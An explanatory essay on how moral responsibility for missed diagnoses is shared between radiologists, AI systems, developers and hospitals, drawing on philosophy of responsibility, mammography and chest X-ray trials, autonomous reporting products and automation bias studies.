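# Dividing Moral Responsibility Between Clinicians and AI in Diagnosis

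## The question, the parties and what moral responsibility requires

Diagnostic AI is software that examines medical images, such as mammograms and brain scans, for signs of disease. Most current systems use machine learning. Their developers adjust a large mathematical function until its output agrees with the labels doctors have given to past images, rather than writing down what a tumour looks like. Hospitals can use assistive AI, where a clinician must consider the system's output before a diagnosis is issued, or autonomous AI, which issues a diagnosis or a normal report without a clinician reading the image. Both will produce errors, and there is no settled view about who should be held responsible for them.

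Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, works at a hospital that uses an assistive AI system. A patient's scan appears on her screen with the AI's result, "normal", and she accepts it and signs the report. The scan in fact shows an early cancer, which has spread by the time the patient develops symptoms. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) discusses nearly the same case, in which a doctor misses a cancer because an imaging system failed to indicate it. The question is who should answer for the miss.

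The radiologist is the most obvious person to hold responsible because she had decision authority, the right to decide what the report says. But other people built, approved and bought the system and set the pace of her work, and some of them may have known more about the system's weaknesses than she did.

### Measuring misses

A miss of this sort is a false negative, a normal result for someone who has the disease. Every reader of images produces some, human or machine, and two measures describe how often a reader goes wrong. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. Suppose that 1,000 people attend for screening and 10 of them have cancer. A reader who flags 9 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 90%. If the same reader clears 891 of the 990 healthy people, the specificity is also 90%, and 99 healthy people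 carry a flag they did not deserve. Should the service recall everyone with a flag, which means calling them back for further tests, 108 people will return and 9 of them will have cancer. (Computer scientists also use "recall" as a name for sensitivity, which causes some confusion.)

For a given reader, the two measures usually trade off. A developer can set a system to flag more readily so that it misses fewer cancers, but more healthy people then face recall, worry and perhaps unnecessary treatment. Someone has made that choice before the radiologist starts reading scans. A miss by itself also does not prove a fault, because even a system that outperformed every radiologist in the country would pass some cancers as normal.

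### From scan to treatment

The patient agrees to the scan and has the most to lose from a wrong report. A technician operates the scanner, software cleans up the image, the AI classifies it, and the radiologist signs a report. The doctor who requested the scan then decides what to do. After a normal report, the doctor often does nothing further, so a false negative can go unnoticed for a long time.

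Verdicchio and Perin imagine how each party to a diagnosis could produce a false negative, using the example of a research tool that measures the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The scanner may malfunction and fail to capture the abnormality. The processing software may remove it from the image, or rescaling the image to match an "average brain", defined partly from other hospitals' data, may hide it. The researchers who chose which measurements matter may have left out the one that the disease alters. The classifier may break, or the clinician may overrule a correct result. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent image readers, adds the people who choose the network's settings and those who supply its training images, since a network may classify a disease as normal if its training data never contained the pattern. Several of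 these errors can occur together.

Well before any patient is involved, hospitals choose the product, train the staff and fit the software into the working day. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Britain's National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for putting an AI system into use, 20 of them legally necessary. Regulators decide whether a product may be sold and for which uses.

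With so many contributors, it is hard to trace an outcome fairly to any individual. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the focus groups and interviews of *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable person to answer for decisions. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians agreed that responsibility stays with them but pointed out that they do not control how the AI systems work.

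### Five senses of "responsible"

Some of the disagreement about such cases arises because "responsibility" has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate the main ones.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. A person or thing has it just by being one of the outcome's causes. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient to bring the outcome about. The AI's wrong result and the radiologist's acceptance of it both meet this test, and so, perhaps, does the hospital's decision to have only one doctor read each scan. Being a cause does not by itself establish blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch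 and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

People also use "responsibilities" to mean duties they hold in advance. The radiologist had a duty to read the scan carefully, whatever the outcome. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to catch every AI error at a speed that leaves no time to look would not be achievable.

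Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, whether or not anyone is to blame. The radiologist owes the patient an account of why the report said "normal", even if her conduct was faultless. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, illustrates this with two examples from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. In the first, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame him, but we expect him to explain and apologise to the family. In the second, someone opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be behind it. On Kiener's view, that person owes no explanation because, unlike the driver, they had no obligation to guard against the harm they caused. Causing a harm that one had an obligation to prevent is enough for answerability, and doctors have an obligation to prevent harm to their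 patients.

Blameworthiness requires more. The radiologist deserves blame if, for example, she signed off without even looking at the image because she wanted to go home. Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation, is separate from blame and may fall on a hospital whose managers did nothing morally wrong.

Moral responsibility in the full sense combines two of these. It means being the proper person to answer for an act or outcome, and to receive blame or praise for it. Kiener differs slightly from Porter and colleagues on how the two fit together. Porter and colleagues think it is reasonable to ask people for their reasons when the outcome was an exercise of their voluntary agency and they could have foreseen it. Kiener's lorry driver does not meet that standard but must still explain himself. If Kiener is right, a radiologist with a complete excuse must still offer the patient an explanation,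 which seems closer to how good doctors behave.

### The control and knowledge conditions

The usual tests for moral responsibility go back to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that we praise and blame voluntary acts, and pardon or sometimes pity involuntary ones. He counted acts as involuntary when they happen under compulsion or because of ignorance. Later philosophers turned these two excuses into two requirements for responsibility. The control condition is that the person was able to affect the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow.

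How much control a person needs to be morally responsible is disputed. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could practically have chosen not to cause the outcome. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible without having had that choice. In his example, Jones decides on an action, unaware that a second man, Black, will force him into it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he acted for his own reasons and seems responsible. Critics reply that Black could be certain of Jones's choice only if something had already determined it, and that assuming this would beg the question. For hospitals, the dispute matters in marginal cases, such as when a radiologist carelessly signs a report of normal findings that the software would have issued anyway.

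The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to meet the knowledge condition: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he has an excuse. He loses it if he ignored a sign above the button or threw away the instructions, because then his ignorance is his own fault. The radiologist is in a similar position. She knew that she was signing a report and that a wrong one could harm the patient, but she may not have known that this result, on this scan, was likely to be wrong.

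Such ignorance is commonly considered culpable if it results from an earlier blameworthy act, such as skipping a training session. Some philosophers hold that the earlier act is blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong. If the person didn't know, they look for a still earlier act to blame. On that view, very few people deserve blame for anything. Mishra, in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, prefers the test of reasonable foreseeability, under which ignorance is culpable if a doctor with the same training and experience could have been expected to foresee the harm. Courts assess medical negligence in roughly the same way, and the test gives an answer without tracing blame through a series of earlier acts.

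### What opacity does to the two conditions

Mishra explains that image-reading networks are opaque because their decisions depend on anything from hundreds to trillions of variables, far more than a human mind can follow. The radiologist sees the word "normal" but not the reasons for it, so she cannot tell whether the system gave little weight to a faint shadow or missed it entirely. This makes the knowledge condition harder to meet, because she cannot use the system's reasoning to foresee which scans it will get wrong.

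AI also weakens the clinician's control over a decision. Ibrahim Habli, in the University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020), describes an intensive care doctor who must decide whether to give more fluid to a patient with sepsis. The decision is the doctor's own if the doctor has weighed all the information, but ownership is less clear if a machine has interpreted the data and advised more fluid, because nobody can fully specify for the machine what a complex treatment is meant to achieve. The radiologist can reject any result, but if the system gives no reasons for it, she can only read the whole scan herself or trust the result, and a heavy workload makes her more likely to trust it. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes practitioners who formally keep oversight but exercise less of it in practice, because they defer to a system they have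 reasons to question.

Developers may also appeal to opacity. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can change their own rules during operation, so nobody has enough control over what they do to assume responsibility for it. He called this a responsibility gap. The argument applies most strongly to systems that keep learning after release.

Giubilini sets out a good reply, which is that human judgement is opaque too. Doctors act on biases they cannot detect and prescribe treatments whose workings nobody understands, yet we still hold them responsible. Relying on an opaque tool is also a decision that somebody makes knowingly. Mishra's account of what a clinician needs to know supports this reply. She needs a justified belief about how accurate the system is on cases like this one, a fair idea of her own accuracy, and a sensible policy for combining the two.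 She can have all of these without seeing inside the network.

I̶t̶ That reply succeeds against the claim that opacity alone excuses everyone, but it makes a great deal depend on the accuracy figures.

A system's overall accuracy may overstate how well it performs on some patients, such as those with dense breasts. Verdicchio and Perin note that dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram, which lowers sensitivity. If the developer measured this difference and the radiologist skipped the training that covered it, she is to blame for not knowing about it, but if nobody measured it, she could hardly have known. Mishra adds that weighing such evidence may require skills that doctors don't normally have, which should reduce the blame for getting it wrong.

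### Whether the AI could be responsible

Most authors say that none of the responsibility belongs to the AI, even though its output helped to cause the miss. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, calls it "almost a foregone conclusion" that robots cannot be morally responsible agents.

Verdicchio and Perin argue that moral agency requires both autonomy, in the modest sense of a normal capacity to deliberate and respond to rules, and sentience, by which they mean awareness of that capacity as one's own. They accept that factors beyond our control shape human choices, so they cannot exclude machines merely because a machine's behaviour has causes. They exclude machines because, although a machine might have a good deal of autonomy, it lacks this awareness. In their view, sanctions motivate people to behave lawfully only if society attaches a meaning to them, and that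 requires an agent who can regard the deed as its own. Nobody would regard the missed cancer as the AI's own deed, and the AI could not do so either. We can still suspend the system, reprogram it or prohibit its use, but only as precautions, as we would with anything dangerous.

Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The decisive point for Porter and colleagues is that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) stresses that people can easily alter software, and that penalties have no lasting effect on a system because an operator can delete whatever memory made it averse to them. Verdicchio and Perin cite many scholars who have a more practical worry, that blaming a machine would take blame off the people behind it.

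The opposing view has a weaker and a stronger form. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed the weaker one, that artificial agents can have a "mind-less morality". Such machines could be moral agents, accountable for their moral actions and open to censure if they misbehave, without being responsible for those actions. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard goes further and looks for a sense in which we can hold machines responsible. A follow-up paper by Tigard contrasts the view that responsibility consists of facts about the agent with the view that it depends on how we react to the agent and deal with it. The second view leaves more room for machines, because our practices can change. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that some philosophers think an artificial system could in principle have the capacities for moral agency, including rationality and normative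 judgement, if its organisation were complex enough.

These arguments are worth considering for agents that may be built in the future. They hardly apply to a program that sorts scans into normal and abnormal, which nobody claims has normative judgement. Even the limited sense of responsibility would give the patient little, since Verdicchio and Perin already recommend withdrawing or retraining the system, and the system cannot explain itself to her or regret what happened.

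Hospitals and companies are better candidates for moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues follow the prevailing view that institutions are moral agents because they consist of people who can choose. The radiologist's employer and the system's developer may therefore share the responsibility with her, or bear most of it. Her share depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether she looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result and whether anyone had told her which cancers the system tends to miss.

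## Dividing decisions about medical images between clinician and AI

Whether the radiologist could have caught the AI's error depends a great deal on how her hospital uses the system. The same software can put a mark on an image that she was going to read anyway, or clear the image so that she never opens it. Seven arrangements cover most of the possibilities, in rough order of rising AI authority:

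| Arrangement | Who decides what the report says | Who can overrule the AI | Error that nobody would see at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks suspicious areas | Radiologist | Radiologist | A cancer without a mark that the radiologist also overlooks |
| AI replaces one of two readers | Radiologists, who meet if the AI or the remaining reader flags the scan | Radiologists at the meeting | A cancer that the AI and the remaining reader both pass |
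| AI sorts the worklist | Radiologist | Radiologist, by reading in a different order | An urgent scan that waited too long for a correct report |
| AI chooses single or double reading | One or two radiologists | Radiologist | A cancer that only the missing second reader would have caught |
| AI settles confident cases and refers the rest | AI for confident cases, radiologist for the rest | Radiologist, if someone still reads the confident cases | A cancer among the confident normal results |
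| AI issues normal reports alone | AI for normal scans, radiologist for all others | Nobody | A cancer in a scan that no clinician opened |
| AI diagnoses alone | AI | A specialist, usually only after a positive result | Disease in a patient with a negative result |

Nearly all the errors in the last column are misses. A false alarm soon becomes apparent, because the patient returns for further tests, which show that she is healthy.

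### Marks, second readings and queues

Software that marks medical images is older than deep learning. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, distinguishes computer-aided detection from computer-aided diagnosis. Computer-aided detection, on sale since the early 2000s, marks a region without judging how suspicious it is, while computer-aided diagnosis adds a level of suspicion. The older tools produced many false alarms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite evidence that they also raised costs so much that screening services could not justify using them. Newer tools do better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI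 marks and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. The radiologist keeps full authority over the decision under this arrangement, though an unmarked image may reassure her more than it should.

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 additional readings. Radiologists are scarce, so an obvious option is to replace one of the two with software. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this by comparing what different combinations of readers would have found in the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. When the AI flagged a case, it went to a consensus meeting,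 where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious version, in which both radiologists stay and the AI can only add cases to the meeting.

Replacing a reader with AI is safest if the AI and the remaining radiologist miss different cancers. If both tend to miss the same faint ones, the patient has lost a reader who might have seen them, and this loss cannot be identified from the detection rate alone.

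Sorting the worklist can delay some patients' diagnoses, although it seems the mildest use of AI because a radiologist still reads every scan. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* describes one such product, which covers seven acute conditions, including bowel obstruction and abdominal aortic aneurysm. Moving some patients up the queue moves others down, so if the software overlooks a bowel obstruction, the patient may wait longer than she would have without the software. Her report will eventually be correct, so an audit that compares reports with diagnoses would not detect the delay.

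### MASAI: an AI score sets the number of readers

The best evidence on sharing decisions between clinicians and AI comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without the AI's marks and then with them.

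Radiologists made every recall decision. Lång and colleagues defend this partly because it reduces false positives and partly because it fits existing legal requirements. The AI controlled how much human attention each woman received. In the trial's safety analysis, which covered the first 80,000 women, 92% of mammograms in the AI group had scores of 1 to 9 and so were read by one radiologist instead of two. The researchers also told radiologists to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This instruction comes close to giving the AI the recall decision, subject to a veto, but the radiologists used the veto freely. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

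The AI arrangement did better in the full results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and false positives were about equally common in both groups.

Finding more cancers does not prove that a service misses fewer dangerous ones, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives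 the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's headline is a little too strong. The trial did establish that AI-supported reading met a standard chosen in advance, which was an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher than with double reading.

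Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers (338 out of 420 with AI, 262 out of 355 without), so most of the improvement reflects extra detections rather than fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers detected were harmless, these figures overstate the improvement. Even with AI, screening did not find about one cancer in five. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

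### PRAIM: confident results and a safety net

An AI system can also decide the cases it scores as clearly low or high and refer the uncertain ones to a radiologist, which developers call decision referral. In its full form, nobody reads the cases the AI decides. The German study PRAIM tested a weaker form, in which radiologists still read every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of its authors worked for Vara, whose software the study tested.

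The software put a "normal" tag on the mammograms it scored as least suspicious, 57% of the total. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist read these without any mark, and if she judged one to be unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region outlined. She could then change her mind or reject the alert. Patients were recalled only after a consensus conference that included the two readers and a head radiologist.

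Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate hardly changed. The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Rejecting the other 1,156 alerts probably spared some healthy women a recall, but radiologists may also have dismissed some cancers that the software had found. Determining which rejections were correct requires two or three years of follow-up.

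PRAIM was larger than MASAI and covered more sites and machines, but was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. Some used it to quickly read the images tagged normal, then returned to their usual viewer for the rest, which left the harder cases in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the results according to who read each mammogram and how the AI had classified it. This correction matters a good deal because the raw detection rates were close, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Because MASAI was randomised, it is the better guide to how many extra cancers AI support finds.

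PRAIM's figures on mammograms tagged normal are its most useful for deciding whether to remove the human reader. Of the 154,891 women with such mammograms in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 and found cancer in 20. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 such mammograms, almost twice the rate. The difference could be due to chance, differences between the radiologists, or the tag making them less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert.

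Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. This is encouraging, but the model includes only cancers that someone found, so it leaves out any that the AI tagged as normal and both radiologists also passed.

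### Reports without a human reader

ChestLink was the first product in Europe to report chest X-rays without a radiologist. Its maker, Oxipit, says that it issues finished reports for X-rays on which it finds no abnormality with high certainty, and that it can handle 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily reporting. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). Hospitals introduce ChestLink in three stages. Oxipit first runs it on past X-rays, then in the background while radiologists report as usual, and only then lets it issue reports. During the first two stages, staff examine cases where the software and the radiologist disagree. In the third, there is no radiologist's report to compare with, but staff can review any case through a dashboard.

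*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, while the radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Only one of the ten misses was critical, a subtle sign of pneumonia. The comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because it cleared very few X-rays. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that ChestLink could remove up to 28% of the normal X-rays from the workload. That is about 120 of the 1,529, or 8%, which is well below Oxipit's range, though the share would be larger at a hospital with healthier patients.

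Vara announced on 2 September 2026 that its AI had become the first product certified "for reporting a screening mammogram as normal, with no radiologist reading it". It received a CE mark, which allows it onto the European market, as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class. The press release, *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (published by VI Partners, 2026), states that at least one radiologist will read every mammogram the AI does not clear. The certificate covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms.

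The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara has not named the body that assessed the product, and that PRAIM, which the company presents as important evidence for the certification, tested AI-supported double reading rather than AI clearing mammograms alone. PRAIM came closest to the certified arrangement in the modelled scenario. Programmes do not have to use the product, and Vara does not expect any to adopt it immediately. National guidelines will determine whether they can adopt it.

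No clinician can overrule Vara's AI on a mammogram that it clears. Vara instead offers control over the whole site through monitoring software called ATMON, which tracks changes in equipment, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. ATMON returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits, which the announcements do not give. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Gefter objects that autonomous AI needs continuous, real-time detection of drift (changes in performance as machines and patients change) and that reliable methods for this "do not exist currently". ATMON would answer this objection if it works as Vara describes. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of such devices, but only from August 2028, according to The Next Web.

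LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, has more authority than either of these products because it issues positive diagnoses as well as negative ones. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018, which made it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Primary care clinics can use it without an eye specialist present. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), one of whom works for the product's maker, report in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for its use and that private insurers have followed.

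The primary care doctor can formally disregard LumineticsCore's result but may not have the skill to read the photograph, so she is poorly placed to correct it. A positive result will normally lead to an appointment with a specialist, who can discover a false alarm, but a patient with a false negative goes home without that check. However, some patients would not otherwise see an eye specialist at all, and for them the fair comparison is with no examination. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines levels of autonomy on a scale partly based on automated driving. Even LumineticsCore falls short of the top level, full autonomy, which covers everything from checking image quality to arranging follow-up.

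### When a human reading is worth having

Suppose that an AI system has classified a scan as normal, and the report will say so unless someone reads it. A human reading is worth having if

p·r·C_miss − (1 − p)·f·C_recall − c_read > 0

Here p is the chance that the patient has the disease despite the AI's result, r is the chance that the reader would catch it, and C_miss is the cost of missing it. The first term is therefore the expected benefit of the reading. The second term is the expected harm to healthy patients, where f is the chance that the reader recalls a healthy person and C_recall is the cost of doing so. The last term, c_read, is the cost of the reader's time. All three costs must be in the same unit.

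A hypothetical example shows how the rule works. A screening service takes one mammogram from each of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The AI clears 7,000 mammograms, including 3 from women with cancer. Radiologists read the other 3,000, including the remaining 57 from women with cancer. The chance of cancer is therefore about 1 in 53 among the mammograms radiologists read and about 1 in 2,333 among those the AI cleared.

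Suppose a radiologist read the 7,000 as well, catching 2 of the 3 cancers and needlessly recalling 1% of the healthy women. The service would find 2 more cancers but add 70 needless recalls and 7,000 readings, or 35 recalls and 3,500 readings for each cancer found. If a needless recall is as bad as 50 extra readings, the radiologist's reading is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least as bad as 5,250 extra readings.

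The amount of reading needed to find one cancer varies widely with the AI's result. In MASAI, radiologists read about 212 mammograms for each cancer found among those scored 8 or 9, and about 5,000 for each one found among those scored 1 to 7. In PRAIM's AI group, two people read every mammogram, so finding one cancer among those tagged normal took about 15,500 readings. It also led to 94 needless recalls. A service could reasonably keep human readers for mammograms like those scored 8 or 9 in MASAI and stop using them for mammograms like those tagged normal in PRAIM.

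Human reading also checks the AI, a benefit the rule leaves out. In the invented service, three women go home with wrong reports, and the radiologists who read the other 3,000 mammograms cannot know about them. Even if radiologists caught all 57 of the cancers they had a chance to see, the total would vary by seven or eight from one round to the next by chance alone, so a software fault that doubled the AI's misses from 3 to 6 would not stand out in the usual statistics. Reading a random 5% of the cleared mammograms would not help much, since those 350 would contain on average 0.15 of a cancer. To detect such a fault, the service would need much larger numbers, or would have to trace later cancers back to the mammograms the AI had cleared.

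### The cost of a miss is a value judgement

A hospital can estimate p, r and f from data and work out c_read from salaries. For C_miss, research can help establish how often a delay shortens a woman's life or means harsher treatment, but not how many healthy women it is worth frightening, or how many hours of a radiologist's time it is worth using, to prevent one such delay. The woman with cancer bears the miss, healthy women bear the recalls, and the hospital pays for the reading, so adding these burdens together requires a view about what these people owe one another.

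Some misses are more harmful than others. Some cancers that have not spread beyond the milk ducts would never have harmed the patient, and finding them exposes her to unnecessary treatment. PRAIM detected 1.4 cancers confined to the milk ducts per 1,000 women with AI support and 0.8 without. An AI with the same error rate as a radiologist may still do more harm, because its misses may be more serious. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, Plesner describes a study in which the AI's mistakes were on average potentially more severe for the patient, probably because radiologists take the clinical situation into account and the AI does not.

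In the same study, the AI at its most cautious threshold cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays and missed 0.1% of the remarkable ones. A looser threshold cleared 47.1% and missed 1%, and the loosest cleared 52.7% and missed 2%. Moving from the middle threshold to the loosest doubles the misses for a fairly small saving in work. Someone who thinks a miss is terrible will choose the first threshold, while someone desperate for radiologists' time may accept the second, and further measurement of the software would not settle their disagreement.

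MASAI's researchers openly weighed interval cancers against workload and decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% in interval cancers would be acceptable. At the control group's rate, that would be roughly one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Other people can examine that figure and object to it. PRAIM instead set its thresholds to tag an average of 60% of mammograms as normal, which is a target for how much the software sorts. That was less worrying while radiologists still read every mammogram. If a programme used such a target to decide which women get no human reader, whoever chose it would be accepting however many missed cancers resulted, without having to state how many were acceptable.

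In Vara's autonomous product, ATMON sets the operating point for each site. A screening programme that wants to make this moral decision itself therefore needs to ask the company how many cancers the product is likely to miss at that setting, and to refuse the setting if the number is too high.

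## Checking whether a clinician can catch the AI's errors

Hospitals that have a radiologist review the AI's results expect her to notice when the AI is wrong. To correct an error, she must see something in the image that conflicts with the AI's result, trust her own reading over it, and change the report. Automation bias can stop her at any of these steps. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, despite conflicting evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since measured it in radiology, usually by showing image readers AI results they knew were wrong.

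### Following a wrong suggestion

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

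These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The comparison also mixes how much right suggestions helped readers with how much wrong ones hurt them.

A later radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much less here, perhaps because the participants had already committed to an answer.

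Some of the effect has little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and the advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

### Trusting the AI's silence

The radiologist who signed the "normal" report had no wrong mark to reject. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this situation with a commercial product in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. A typical reader found about 10 of those 14 cancers without AI and 5 or 6 with it (median sensitivity of 71% and 39%). Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per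 second with AI.

False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram for which six of the ten readers wanted to recall the patient when reading unaided. Only two did with the AI, which had marked three areas but given them fairly low scores that may have reassured the readers.

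This study improves on the 2023 experiment because it used real software and compared each reader with her own unaided performance. But it was small, the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, and every reader did the unaided round first. Hall (2026) writes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience of working with AI. The fall from 71% to 39% is good evidence that the AI's silence misleads readers, but these limitations make it a poor estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

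Other readers have improved with AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the chance that a reader would rate a random cancer case more suspicious than a random healthy one rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The radiologists also spent longer looking at the area containing the cancer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%).

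Gommers and colleagues reasonably call this a more efficient search. It is efficient if the AI has marked the cancer, but it makes a miss more likely if the cancer is somewhere else. AI can therefore raise a radiologist's overall accuracy while making her worse at catching the AI's own misses. The extra cancers found in MASAI and PRAIM show that radiologists and AI can do better together, but not that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's errors.

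### Rare errors and short readings

AI errors are much rarer in a clinic than in these experiments. Eisemann and colleagues describe screening as the repetitive reading of hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. In the invented service from the previous section, 3 of the 7,000 mammograms the AI cleared contained cancer. A radiologist who read 300 of the cleared mammograms a week would see a cancer the AI had missed about once every eight weeks. If she missed it too, she would probably not hear about it for months or years, if at all.

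Accurate AI may also make people less careful. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI to help judge applicants' maths skills from their résumés. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly, and did worse than recruiters with a poorer AI. If radiologists respond the same way, then as the software improves and makes fewer errors, they will find the remaining ones harder to catch.

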